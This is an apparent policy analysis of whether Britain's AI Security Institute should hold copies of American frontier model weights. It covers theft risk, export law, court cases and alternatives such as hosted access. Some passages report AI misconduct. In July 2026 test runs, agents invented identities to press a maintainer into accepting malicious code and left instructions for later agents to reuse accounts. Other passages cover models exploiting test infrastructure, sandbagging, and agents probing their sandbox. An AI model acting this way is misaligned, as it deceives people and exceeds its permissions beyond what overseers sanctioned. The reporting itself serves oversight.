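The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could get legally. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap lasts, a hostile state that stole a new model would gain a few months over one that waited for a comparable open-weight model. It could still do serious damage in that time if the model finds flaws that nobody has fixed.

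### How much risk a second site adds

Suppose a hostile state has a probability p of stealing a model's weights from the developer within a year, and a probability q of stealing them from a British site. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets them from at least one site is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q(1 − p)

so the British copy adds q(1 − p). Nobody knows the real values, and the figures here are only illustrations. With p at 10%, a weaker British site with a 20% risk would raise the total to 28%. A stronger one with a 2% risk would raise it to 11.8%.

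| Yearly risk at the developer | Total with a British site at 2% | Total with a British site at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 60.0% |

If Irving is right and p is high, the British copy matters less, because a determined state would probably get the weights anyway. The American objection therefore becomes stronger as American security improves. A British site with a 20% risk of theft raises the total risk by a fifth when the developer's own risk is 50%, but accounts for almost all of the total when the developer's risk is 1%.

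In practice the two risks would not be independent. If both sites ran the same software, one flaw could expose both, so the second copy would add less risk than the formula suggests. A state with few good hackers might also attack only the easier site. If p is 10%, the total risk would then be 20% with the weaker British site and still 10% with the stronger one. But sending the weights to Britain would create an opportunity for theft that the formula leaves out.

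The formula also treats the developer as a single site, which is unrealistic for a released model. In February Anthropic was offering its main commercial models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a model were stored at 20 sites, each with a yearly risk of 0.5%, the total yearly risk would be about 9.5%, and a twenty-first site with the same risk would raise it to about 10%. But an unreleased model is probably stored in fewer places, and AISI most wants to test models before release.

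Britain could reduce the risk by deleting its copy quickly. A site with a 20% risk over a year has a risk of about 1.7% over four weeks, if attacks are equally likely at any time. Quick deletion would help less against spies who were already in the network and could wait for the next model.

### What is known of AISI's own security

No public assessment appears to place AISI on RAND's scale, so an outsider cannot tell which column of the table is more accurate. AISI has published some evidence about its research systems. In April 2026 it described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

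In July AISI reported using frontier models to search its own platform for misconfigured cloud settings. On 1 October it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Looking for its own weaknesses is good practice but does not show that the institute could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Ministers could put a British copy in a classified facility guarded by people who protect military secrets, rather than on AISI's ordinary research systems. That might well be safer than a commercial data centre, but even intelligence agencies have failed to keep sensitive software secure. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from America's National Security Agency (NSA), and the WannaCry attackers used one of them in malware that disrupted British hospitals.

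### The tests of July 2026

American officials would also point to the tests in which AI agents working for AISI acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave seven models the same hacking challenge on two simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. In ten of the 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

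AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though it acknowledged that some had limited effects outside the test. It also accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The incident mostly concerns test design. AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. It could have happened whether the weights were in London or California. American companies had similar trouble that month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured environment run by an outside firm, and eWeek reports that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown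 flaw in the company's test infrastructure before reaching Hugging Face.

The timing of AISI's response shows why a store of weights would need controls that block a large transfer before it starts, and preferably no internet connection at all. The institute's security team noticed the unsanctioned behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour, but a thief with a fast connection could copy two terabytes in half that time.

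AISI has since started building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These should make its tests safer, but a secure store for model weights would need its own design and inspection.

### What testers lose without a copy

Much of AISI's published work requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its answers, and more computing power often improves this work more than deeper access would. In 2026 AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A developer can provide more computing power without sending anyone the weights.

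A custody copy would be unsuitable for some tests. AISI looks for ways around the filters on commercial models and has tried to evade the monitors that companies run on their own AI agents. These filters and monitors are separate programs on the developer's systems, so a weights file does not contain them.

Deeper access helps most when a model may be hiding something. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams investigated a model the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The experiment does not show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

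AISI published the results of a similar contest in December 2025. It tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied on prompts failed against models that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used internal activations were more promising but not reliable. Further training recovered hidden ability best, sometimes with a single correct example, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, which caused false alarms.

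Testers therefore need access to activations to look for hidden deception, and the ability to fine-tune a model to find abilities that retraining could bring out. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data to keep them safe. It found the method effective, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo it, a weakness that prompts alone would not have revealed.

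A tester can do both kinds of work on a developer's server, so neither requires a copy. A copy would let AISI keep trying for longer, but even unlimited access could not prove that a model lacks an ability. When a model completes a task, testers learn that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound. A failure may only mean that testers have not found the right method.

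A copy would also offer privacy and independence. AISI could use classified material without the developer watching, and could keep working if the developer or the White House withdrew cooperation. The independence would be limited, because it would cover only models that Britain had already received. Even if AISI had held every earlier Anthropic model in September 2026, it would not have had Mythos 5.1.

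### Alternatives to sending the file

Deeper hosted access would cover most research on activations and fine-tuning, and the developer can end it if something goes wrong. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. They could use that model for about two weeks but took no weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

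The main drawback is that the developer can see what the testers ask. American agencies have partly addressed this with Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to them on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Only people with security clearance can use it, and only from accredited networks. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor that use. A British equivalent would let AISI test with classified material while Amazon or a similar company guarded the weights.

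Such a system would still be another site, so the earlier calculation would apply to it, and an American operator would remain under American law. Its models might also lag behind public ones, while AISI wants models before anyone else has them. In February the best Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Opus 4.6.

British staff could instead work at the developer's offices, which would be convenient because AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024. Anthropic has already let an outsider examine its internal systems. In early 2026, an employee of METR, an American organisation that tests models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But that was a short review of one system by one person, and British visitors would also have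 trouble using classified material in a company's building.

Visitors also pose a security risk. Anthropic counts anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights as a sophisticated insider, and it does not claim it can stop such people. A British tester with extensive permissions would fit that definition. The company could reduce the risk by giving visitors supervised computers that return results but cannot access the weights.

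Sealed computing could protect both sides' secrets. Some recent chips keep data encrypted in memory while they process it, and produce a signed record of the program they are running. A developer would send encrypted weights to such a machine, check the record, and release the key only if the machine was running the agreed test. AISI would encrypt its questions in the same way. Neither would see the other's data, and each would receive only the results they had agreed to share. In 2023 the UK government listed a related idea, secure methods of fine-tuning, among the tools AISI might build.

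OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this kind of exchange with Anthropic and AISI, using a small public model in place of Claude. The test worked, but a frontier model runs across many chips, which are harder to seal. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than open-ended research, because testers studying activations keep changing their programs, and both sides would have to approve each change.

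The seal is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to the memory. If the machine were in a British government building, the developer would have to trust the guards as well as the encryption. AISI would face the same risk to its questions if the machine were in the developer's data centre.

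Joint testing with CAISI would need the least new technology. AISI could contribute its tests and expertise while CAISI used its existing agreements to obtain the model. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, the assessment did not show whether Washington would share access to an unreleased American one. AISI would depend on CAISI for access and might have to reveal its private tests to another government.

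For most of AISI's work, deeper hosted access seems the best of these options because it allows nearly all the useful research without creating another store of weights. A classified or sealed system would be worth the extra cost and risk for the few tests that involve state secrets. The main argument for a custody copy is that the United States might cut off Britain's access, which is more a political problem than a scientific one.

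### The concern over cryptography

Even hosted access may alarm American officials when a model's answers are dangerous. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Eight technology companies urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to Mehta, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had software that could break certain encryption standards protecting financial systems and national security information.

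The NSA says foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Faisal notes that if one of them stole the discoveries or made them independently, it could in theory read huge amounts of sensitive Western data.

A method for breaking encryption may fit on a few pages, so limits on large data transfers would not stop it from getting out. A tester without access to the weights could still ask a capable model with its safeguards off to look for weaknesses in encryption. AISI normally asks developers to remove those safeguards for its hacking tests. American officials could therefore object to a remote test of cryptography almost as strongly as to a copy of the weights.

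Britain would have a good reply, because its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has long shared codebreaking secrets with the NSA, in a partnership their predecessors began during the Second World War. British banks and ministries also rely on much of the same encryption. The two governments could leave cryptography out of AISI's tests and give that work to GCHQ and the NSA. AISI would then have to rely on other agencies to learn about one of the most dangerous capabilities a new model might have.

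## What would happen if Britain demanded the weights today

Suppose Parliament has passed the kind of law the Commons business committee wants. In early December 2026, a British regulator serves an access notice on an American developer with an office in London, giving it 14 days to let AISI test a trained but unreleased model. The weights are on servers in Oregon. The law and the notice are hypothetical, but the American rules, British cases and penalties described here are real.

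The regulator could demand a copy of the weights to be held in London, deep hosted access for testers in London, or tests by AISI staff at the developer's offices in California. The developer's legal risk depends partly on which option the regulator chooses, but more on whether the US government objects.

### If Washington does nothing

The developer could probably obey any of these demands without an American licence.

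Sending a custody copy to London would be an export. But BIS repealed its entry for model weights in November, so a general-purpose model most likely falls into the residual class EAR99 and needs no licence for a British government body. The control list's entries for hacking tools are also worth checking, since AISI would be most interested in models that can write exploits. These entries cover software "specially designed" for such work, which probably excludes a general-purpose model but might include a version tuned for offensive hacking.

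For hosted access, the developer could rely on BIS's older cloud opinions, which Mayer Brown notes were still on BIS's website in late June. Those opinions leave it unclear whether activations and gradients count as exported technology, but even if they do, they are probably EAR99 too.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release*, anyone who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release of technology or software needs the same authorisation as for exporting it. This makes no difference while the weights need no licence. If BIS required a licence for the weights alone, the developer could be liable for giving the British government a login that allowed it to copy them, but probably not for one that only allowed it to run experiments.

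Tests in California might involve a deemed export if foreign staff studied the model's internals. AISI could try to avoid that by using only American citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule exempts. But any technology they sent back to Britain would still be an export. BIS might also argue that a release to an AISI employee is a release to AISI, which is a foreign person.

### If Commerce sends a letter

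An is-informed letter could change the position within hours. The table separates the ordinary rules from the theory that Commerce used in June 2026.

| British demand | Without a letter | After a letter covering that access | Strength of the American legal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody copy in London | An export, but very probably no licence needed | Licence needed | Strong on whether this is an export, less certain on whether the EAR cover weights |
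| Deep hosted access from London | No export for prompts and answers, unclear for internals, very probably no licence needed | Licence needed if the June theory is right | Weak for prompts, stronger for activations and gradients |
| British staff in California | Possibly a deemed export if they study internals, very probably no licence needed | Licence needed for any release to foreign staff, and for all their use if the June theory is right | Weak for prompts, stronger if staff can inspect or copy the weights |

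Travelling to California would not avoid the licence requirement in a letter like June's. When Commerce withdrew that letter, it listed "deemed export or deemed reexport" among the activities that no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce would still need legal grounds, and both grounds it used in June are questionable. Officials could argue that the rule on military-intelligence users covers a British notice because Chinese spies might steal a custody copy from London. That argument is much weaker for hosted access, because no file would move.

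Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control under 0Y521, a holding category in the control list, as it did for satellite-image software in 2020. A published control would be easier to defend than another letter to one company. It could also be worse for AISI, because almost no licence exceptions cover that category, and the one for cooperating governments does not.

If the developer applied for a licence, other departments would normally have 30 days to review the application, and BIS would have to decide it or refer it upwards within 90 days. A decision can come sooner, but the British notice would allow only 14 days.

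### Penalties on each side

Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, caps the civil penalty for each violation at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The $300,000 figure had risen to $374,474 by August 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*.

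A file that the developer gives away is hard to value. If BIS valued a model at $1 billion because it cost that much to train, the maximum civil fine would be $2 billion. BIS has imposed large fines, including the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

Commerce can also ban a company from exporting. If the June theory is right and hosted use counts as an export, such a ban could stop an AI developer from serving any foreign customer. A board would probably fear this more than the fine.

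Parliament would set the British penalty for refusing. In December 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, fined the German carmaker BMW AG £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, for refusing to answer a notice. A year of refusal would cost about £5.5 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Parliament has since let the CMA fine companies 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each further day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would face $500 million, plus about $6.8 million a day. Under the Online Safety Act's 10% maximum, it would face up to $5 billion.

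Britain can therefore match the American fines, but it could hardly match the threat of prison for executives in California. Extradition normally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, and refusing to hand over the weights would not be a crime in the United States, where the law forbids handing them over. Parliament could make managers in London criminally liable, but those managers may have no control over the weights.

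Collecting a fine could also be difficult, because American courts generally do not enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. Britain could still seize the developer's British assets.

### Would a British court excuse the developer?

The notice would have to reach the American parent, because the London office might be unable to obtain the weights. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company, to produce documents it held abroad. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that KBR had no fixed place of business in Britain and had never carried on business there.

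In *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024), by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that the CMA could demand documents from both German parent companies in competition investigations, even though neither had a British branch. The court also rejected the argument that British subsidiaries had to produce only what they themselves controlled, because competition law treats a corporate group as a single "undertaking".

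An AI law would not automatically use that concept, so Parliament should state that notices can apply to foreign parent companies. After a tribunal ruled against the CMA, ministers proposed a similar clarification, an amendment confirming that its powers applied abroad, according to the law firm Ashurst.

Once the notice reached the parent, the developer would probably argue that American law gave it a reasonable excuse for not complying. The BMW case does not settle that argument. BMW AG had told the CMA that voluntary compliance might breach German and EU data protection law, but the appeal was about the reach of the CMA's notice. English courts have discussed foreign prohibitions more fully in disputes over evidence.

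The main authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2019). The Iranian bank had sued the Treasury, initially for about $4 billion, over sanctions that the Supreme Court later found unlawful. The Treasury wanted the identities of customers in the bank's records. An expert for the bank said that disclosing them would breach Iranian criminal law, even if an English court ordered it.

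The judges accepted that disclosure would be a crime, but ordered it anyway. They held that a court must weigh the actual risk of prosecution against the importance of the documents to a fair trial. The bank's expert had given only one example of a prosecution, which involved staff who disclosed the details of more than 200,000 customers without authorisation. The trial judge had restricted access to the documents to named people on the government side, an arrangement known as a confidentiality ring.

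English courts reached a similar result in 2025, when investors suing Standard Chartered for about £1.5 billion sought documents that the bank held under US confidentiality rules. US regulators had refused to let the bank disclose most of them. According to Cooley's *Disclosure*, the trial judge found that the bank had "got nowhere near" showing a real risk of criminal prosecution over its communications with regulators. The Court of Appeal upheld his disclosure order, which also covered reports of suspicious transactions. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Standard Chartered PLC fails to resist disclosure of US regulatory documents*, the dispute by then concerned about 176 documents, and the bank had argued that it could face fines of up to $250,000.

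These rulings seem to favour the British regulator, but the AI developer would have much better evidence than the companies in those cases had. It could show the court a letter to the company from the US commerce secretary threatening prosecution if it exported the model, whereas in Standard Chartered's case the American regulators had withheld consent but had not intervened. A court can also refuse to order disclosure if the risk of prosecution is convincing. In Bank Mellat, for example, the trial judge refused to make the bank identify customers in its Turkish records.

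An AI developer served with a notice would also be closer to a third party than to a litigant in an English court. In a 1986 case quoted in Bank Mellat, Mr Justice Hoffmann said of litigants, "If you join the game you must play according to the local rules." But he set aside an order for an American bank to produce papers held in New York, because the bank was not a party to the case. A regulator could reply that the developer had chosen to do business in Britain.

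A British court would probably excuse a developer that withheld a custody copy after receiving an is-informed letter, unless the statute ruled out that defence. It is less certain to excuse one that withheld hosted access. If the letter depended on the June theory, the court might expect the developer to have sought a licence or challenged the letter. An informal White House request should not be enough as an excuse. The evidence cases are only a guide, because judges in those cases use their own discretion and a statute could set a different test.

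Parliament has already given telecoms companies a clearer defence. Under section 85 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a foreign operator asked for communications data only has to take steps abroad that are reasonably practicable. Any decision about what is reasonably practicable must take account of restrictions under foreign law and whether the operator can comply without breaching them. The Act uses the same wording for certain warrants, according to the text reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight.

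Britain's rules for technical capability notices, the kind Apple received, do not mention foreign law. Under section 255 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must first consult the company and consider the notice's feasibility, cost and "any other effect" on the company. Such effects could include a risk of prosecution abroad, but the minister need only take that risk into account. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2024), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, confirms that companies outside Britain have a duty to comply. Ministers can seek an injunction to enforce some of these notices abroad. If Parliament copied section 255 for AI models, developers would have much less protection than under section 85.

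### Would an American court excuse the export?

American law gives the developer less room to argue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Effect on foreign laws and regulations*, complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with the other. BIS therefore anticipated conflicting duties but did not create an exemption for them.

US courts consider comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws. In a 1987 case involving the French company Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to weigh when foreign law restricts the production of evidence. These include the importance and origin of the documents, how specific the request is, whether the information is available another way, and each country's interests. Courts can still enforce a demand for records after weighing these factors. In 2019 a federal appeals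 court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that said Chinese law prevented them from handing over records in an investigation into North Korea.

In those cases, an American authority wanted information that foreign law protected. Here Britain would want something that American law protected, so the developer would need a different argument, known as foreign sovereign compulsion. American courts have recognised it mainly in competition cases, and US enforcement agencies have limited it to conduct that a foreign government compels on its own territory, whereas sending a file from Oregon takes place in the United States. According to the American Law Institute's influential 1987 summary of foreign relations law, a country generally may not require someone to do something in another country that is illegal there.

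The British order would not prevent a criminal conviction either. A developer that read the letter and sent the weights anyway could hardly claim not to have known this was unlawful. The order might persuade prosecutors to seek a smaller penalty, but a sensible board would not rely on that.

Britain and the United States had a conflict of this kind in 1982, when President Reagan extended controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign companies that used American technology. Britain ordered four companies not to comply, using the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. One of them, John Brown Engineering, shipped its turbines from Scotland, and the United States restricted the company's access to American oil and gas technology. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver compressors. The United States penalised the subsidiary, and an American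 judge refused to give Dresser emergency relief. Reagan lifted the controls that November after talks with the allies.

Britain would be in a weaker position with an AI model than it was with the turbines, because the turbines were already in Scotland and the weights are in Oregon. The 1980 Act would not help ministers get the weights out of the United States either, since it deals with foreign trade measures that apply to conduct outside the foreign country's own territory. The Act might become useful once AISI held a copy, if Washington tried to stop a British company from running the model.

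### How the 14 days might go

A developer that received a demand for a custody copy would very probably tell the US government on the first day. Commerce would not have to object, but it would have good reasons to, and before the end of the week it could send an is-informed letter requiring an export licence. The developer would then apply for the licence, tell the British regulator that it could not legally comply and perhaps offer hosted access, but AISI would still have no copy on day 14.

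The regulator could begin penalty proceedings, but these are slow. The CMA sent its notice to BMW on 1 April 2022 and imposed the fine eight months later. The Court of Appeal did not rule on the CMA's powers until January 2024, more than 21 months after the notice. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026, a developer could launch nine newer models in that time. If Britain eventually won, the fine might deter other companies, but AISI would still have lost the chance to test the model before release.

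A notice demanding hosted access would be more likely to lead to AISI testing the model. The largest developers already have the systems to provide that access and could do so within days if Washington did not intervene. If the White House asked the company to wait, as it did in September, the British penalty would give the company a reason to refuse that request, and Commerce would have to decide whether to send a letter.

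Sending testers to California might take longer. A British notice could require the developer to admit them, but it could not require American officials to issue visas. British officials would also have to avoid appearing to conduct an inspection abroad. In the BMW case, the CMA told the court that a raid on business premises abroad was "out of the question". A visit at the company's invitation is different, but the distinction is less clear if the company faces a British fine for refusing the visit.

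### Trade agreements and source code

An American developer might also cite Britain's promises not to demand companies' source code, but these would probably not apply. The promises are in several trade agreements and protect software owned by people or companies from the other countries in each agreement. The United States has no comprehensive trade agreement with Britain, and the two countries' 2025 trade deal has no source-code clause. The United States is also not a member of the CPTPP, a mainly Pacific trade bloc that Britain joined in 2024.

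The source code clauses could matter if a company in Japan or France owned the model, but they would be hard to apply to weights. Source code is a program in the form that people write, and people don't write weights. Britain's agreement with Japan also covers an "algorithm" expressed in source code, which weights usually aren't. A lawyer could argue that weights do the same job as an algorithm, and no tribunal seems to have decided the point. An order for the program that runs or trains the model would be more likely to breach the clauses.

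The CPTPP clause applies only when a government makes access a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A separate duty to let AISI test a model might fall outside it, but a ban on selling untested models would be closer to what it forbids. Britain's agreement with the EU is broader and bars demands for source code whether or not they are tied to such a condition. It exempts regulators protecting the public online, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

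Security exceptions would give Britain another defence. Under the CPTPP, a country may take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The exception in the EU agreement is narrower and refers to matters such as arms, nuclear material and emergencies in international relations. Britain could more easily use either exception to justify testing whether a model helps with biological weapons than to justify a general check on the model's quality.

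The United States could ask Britain for a stronger promise in future trade talks. The agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 barred Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. That wording would cover weights much more clearly.

### Ways to avoid a collision

The simplest way to protect developers is to give companies a defence when foreign law prevents them from complying. Parliament could adapt section 85 for this purpose and require the company to do whatever remains lawful. Britain would avoid punishing a company for obeying a binding foreign order, and could still get logs, test results or limited access. However, the US government would keep a complete veto whenever it issued a valid prohibition.

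A company that disliked the notice might encourage BIS to send one. Parliament could make this harder by requiring the company to disclose its contacts with American officials about the notice and to show an actual risk of prosecution. The defence should not cover informal requests, because the White House could then block a British test with a phone call, and the law would add little to the voluntary system.

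Britain could also require the developer to apply for any American licence it needs, and pause the deadline during the review. This would force BIS to give a formal answer and give British ministers something specific to lobby for. But Washington could still refuse or delay, and a model might reach the public before the 90 days ended. The duty should apply only when a licence is already required, since a routine application for every test would invite BIS to control tests it doesn't control now.

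Letting developers satisfy every notice with hosted access would solve more of the problem. Britain would get most of the scientific benefit, and there would be no store of weights in London for Washington to object to. American officials could still send a letter based on the June theory, but they would be stopping an ally from using a model on an American server. Congress could strengthen their power to do this by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act. Parliament could leave out the power to demand custody copies, which would make the law easier to defend in Washington.

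The regulator could wait for American agencies to test first. This would address the White House's stated reason for its September request, and Britain might benefit from the American results. But Washington would control the timing, so AISI could end up testing a model after its release. To reduce that risk, AISI could start when the Americans finished or after 30 days, whichever came first, and always before release. Setting this limit in British law could not stop Washington from sending a letter before the 30 days ended.

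A bilateral agreement is the only one of these options that could remove the American legal obstacle in advance. Modelled on the CLOUD Act agreement, it could list the institutes that may test models, the access they may have, the security standards they must meet and the limits on sharing what they learn. BIS could then create a licence exception for those tests, probably without the new act of Congress that the CLOUD Act agreement required.

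Britain would gain more secure access than it has now, but would have to accept limits on its own notices. It would probably have to give up custody copies and offer American testers similar access to models developed in Britain. Washington would also want a right to terminate. A one-month termination clause, like the one in the CLOUD Act agreement, would give Britain little protection in a serious dispute. A notice period long enough for tests already under way to finish would be more useful to AISI.

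If Britain passes a law before reaching any agreement, hosted access with a narrow foreign-law defence seems the best combination. It would help against informal pressure without asking a company to commit a crime. A British statute probably could not override a letter like June's, because the company, its executives and the model would all be subject to American law.

### The European Commission's power

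The EU has already adopted part of what Britain is debating. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to check a developer's compliance or investigate serious risks. It can ask for access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

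Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission might argue that a copy of the weights is an appropriate technical means, but the article's reference to interfaces suggests that hosted access is the normal method. The Commission's power also mainly covers models that developers have placed on the European market, so it is a doubtful basis for demanding a model that is not yet on sale.

The article also doesn't explain what happens if American law forbids a developer to comply. The Commission's record in competition cases suggests it would be cautious. According to the Court of Appeal in the BMW case, the Commission gave evidence in 2018 that it sent requests to companies outside Europe but had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines against them. It often sent the request to a European subsidiary instead. That works for emails and contracts that the subsidiary can get from its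 parent, but less well for weights under an American export control.

Washington has opposed European technology rules in general by threatening tariffs and imposing a visa ban on Thierry Breton. In 2025 it also objected to the AI Act's code of practice before the code was finished. None of this was a response to a demand for a particular model. The Commission has been able to enforce its power only since August 2026 and does not appear to have used it against an American developer. If it does, BIS will have to decide whether to treat a European test on an American server as an export, and Britain will have better evidence of how Washington might respond to a British notice.
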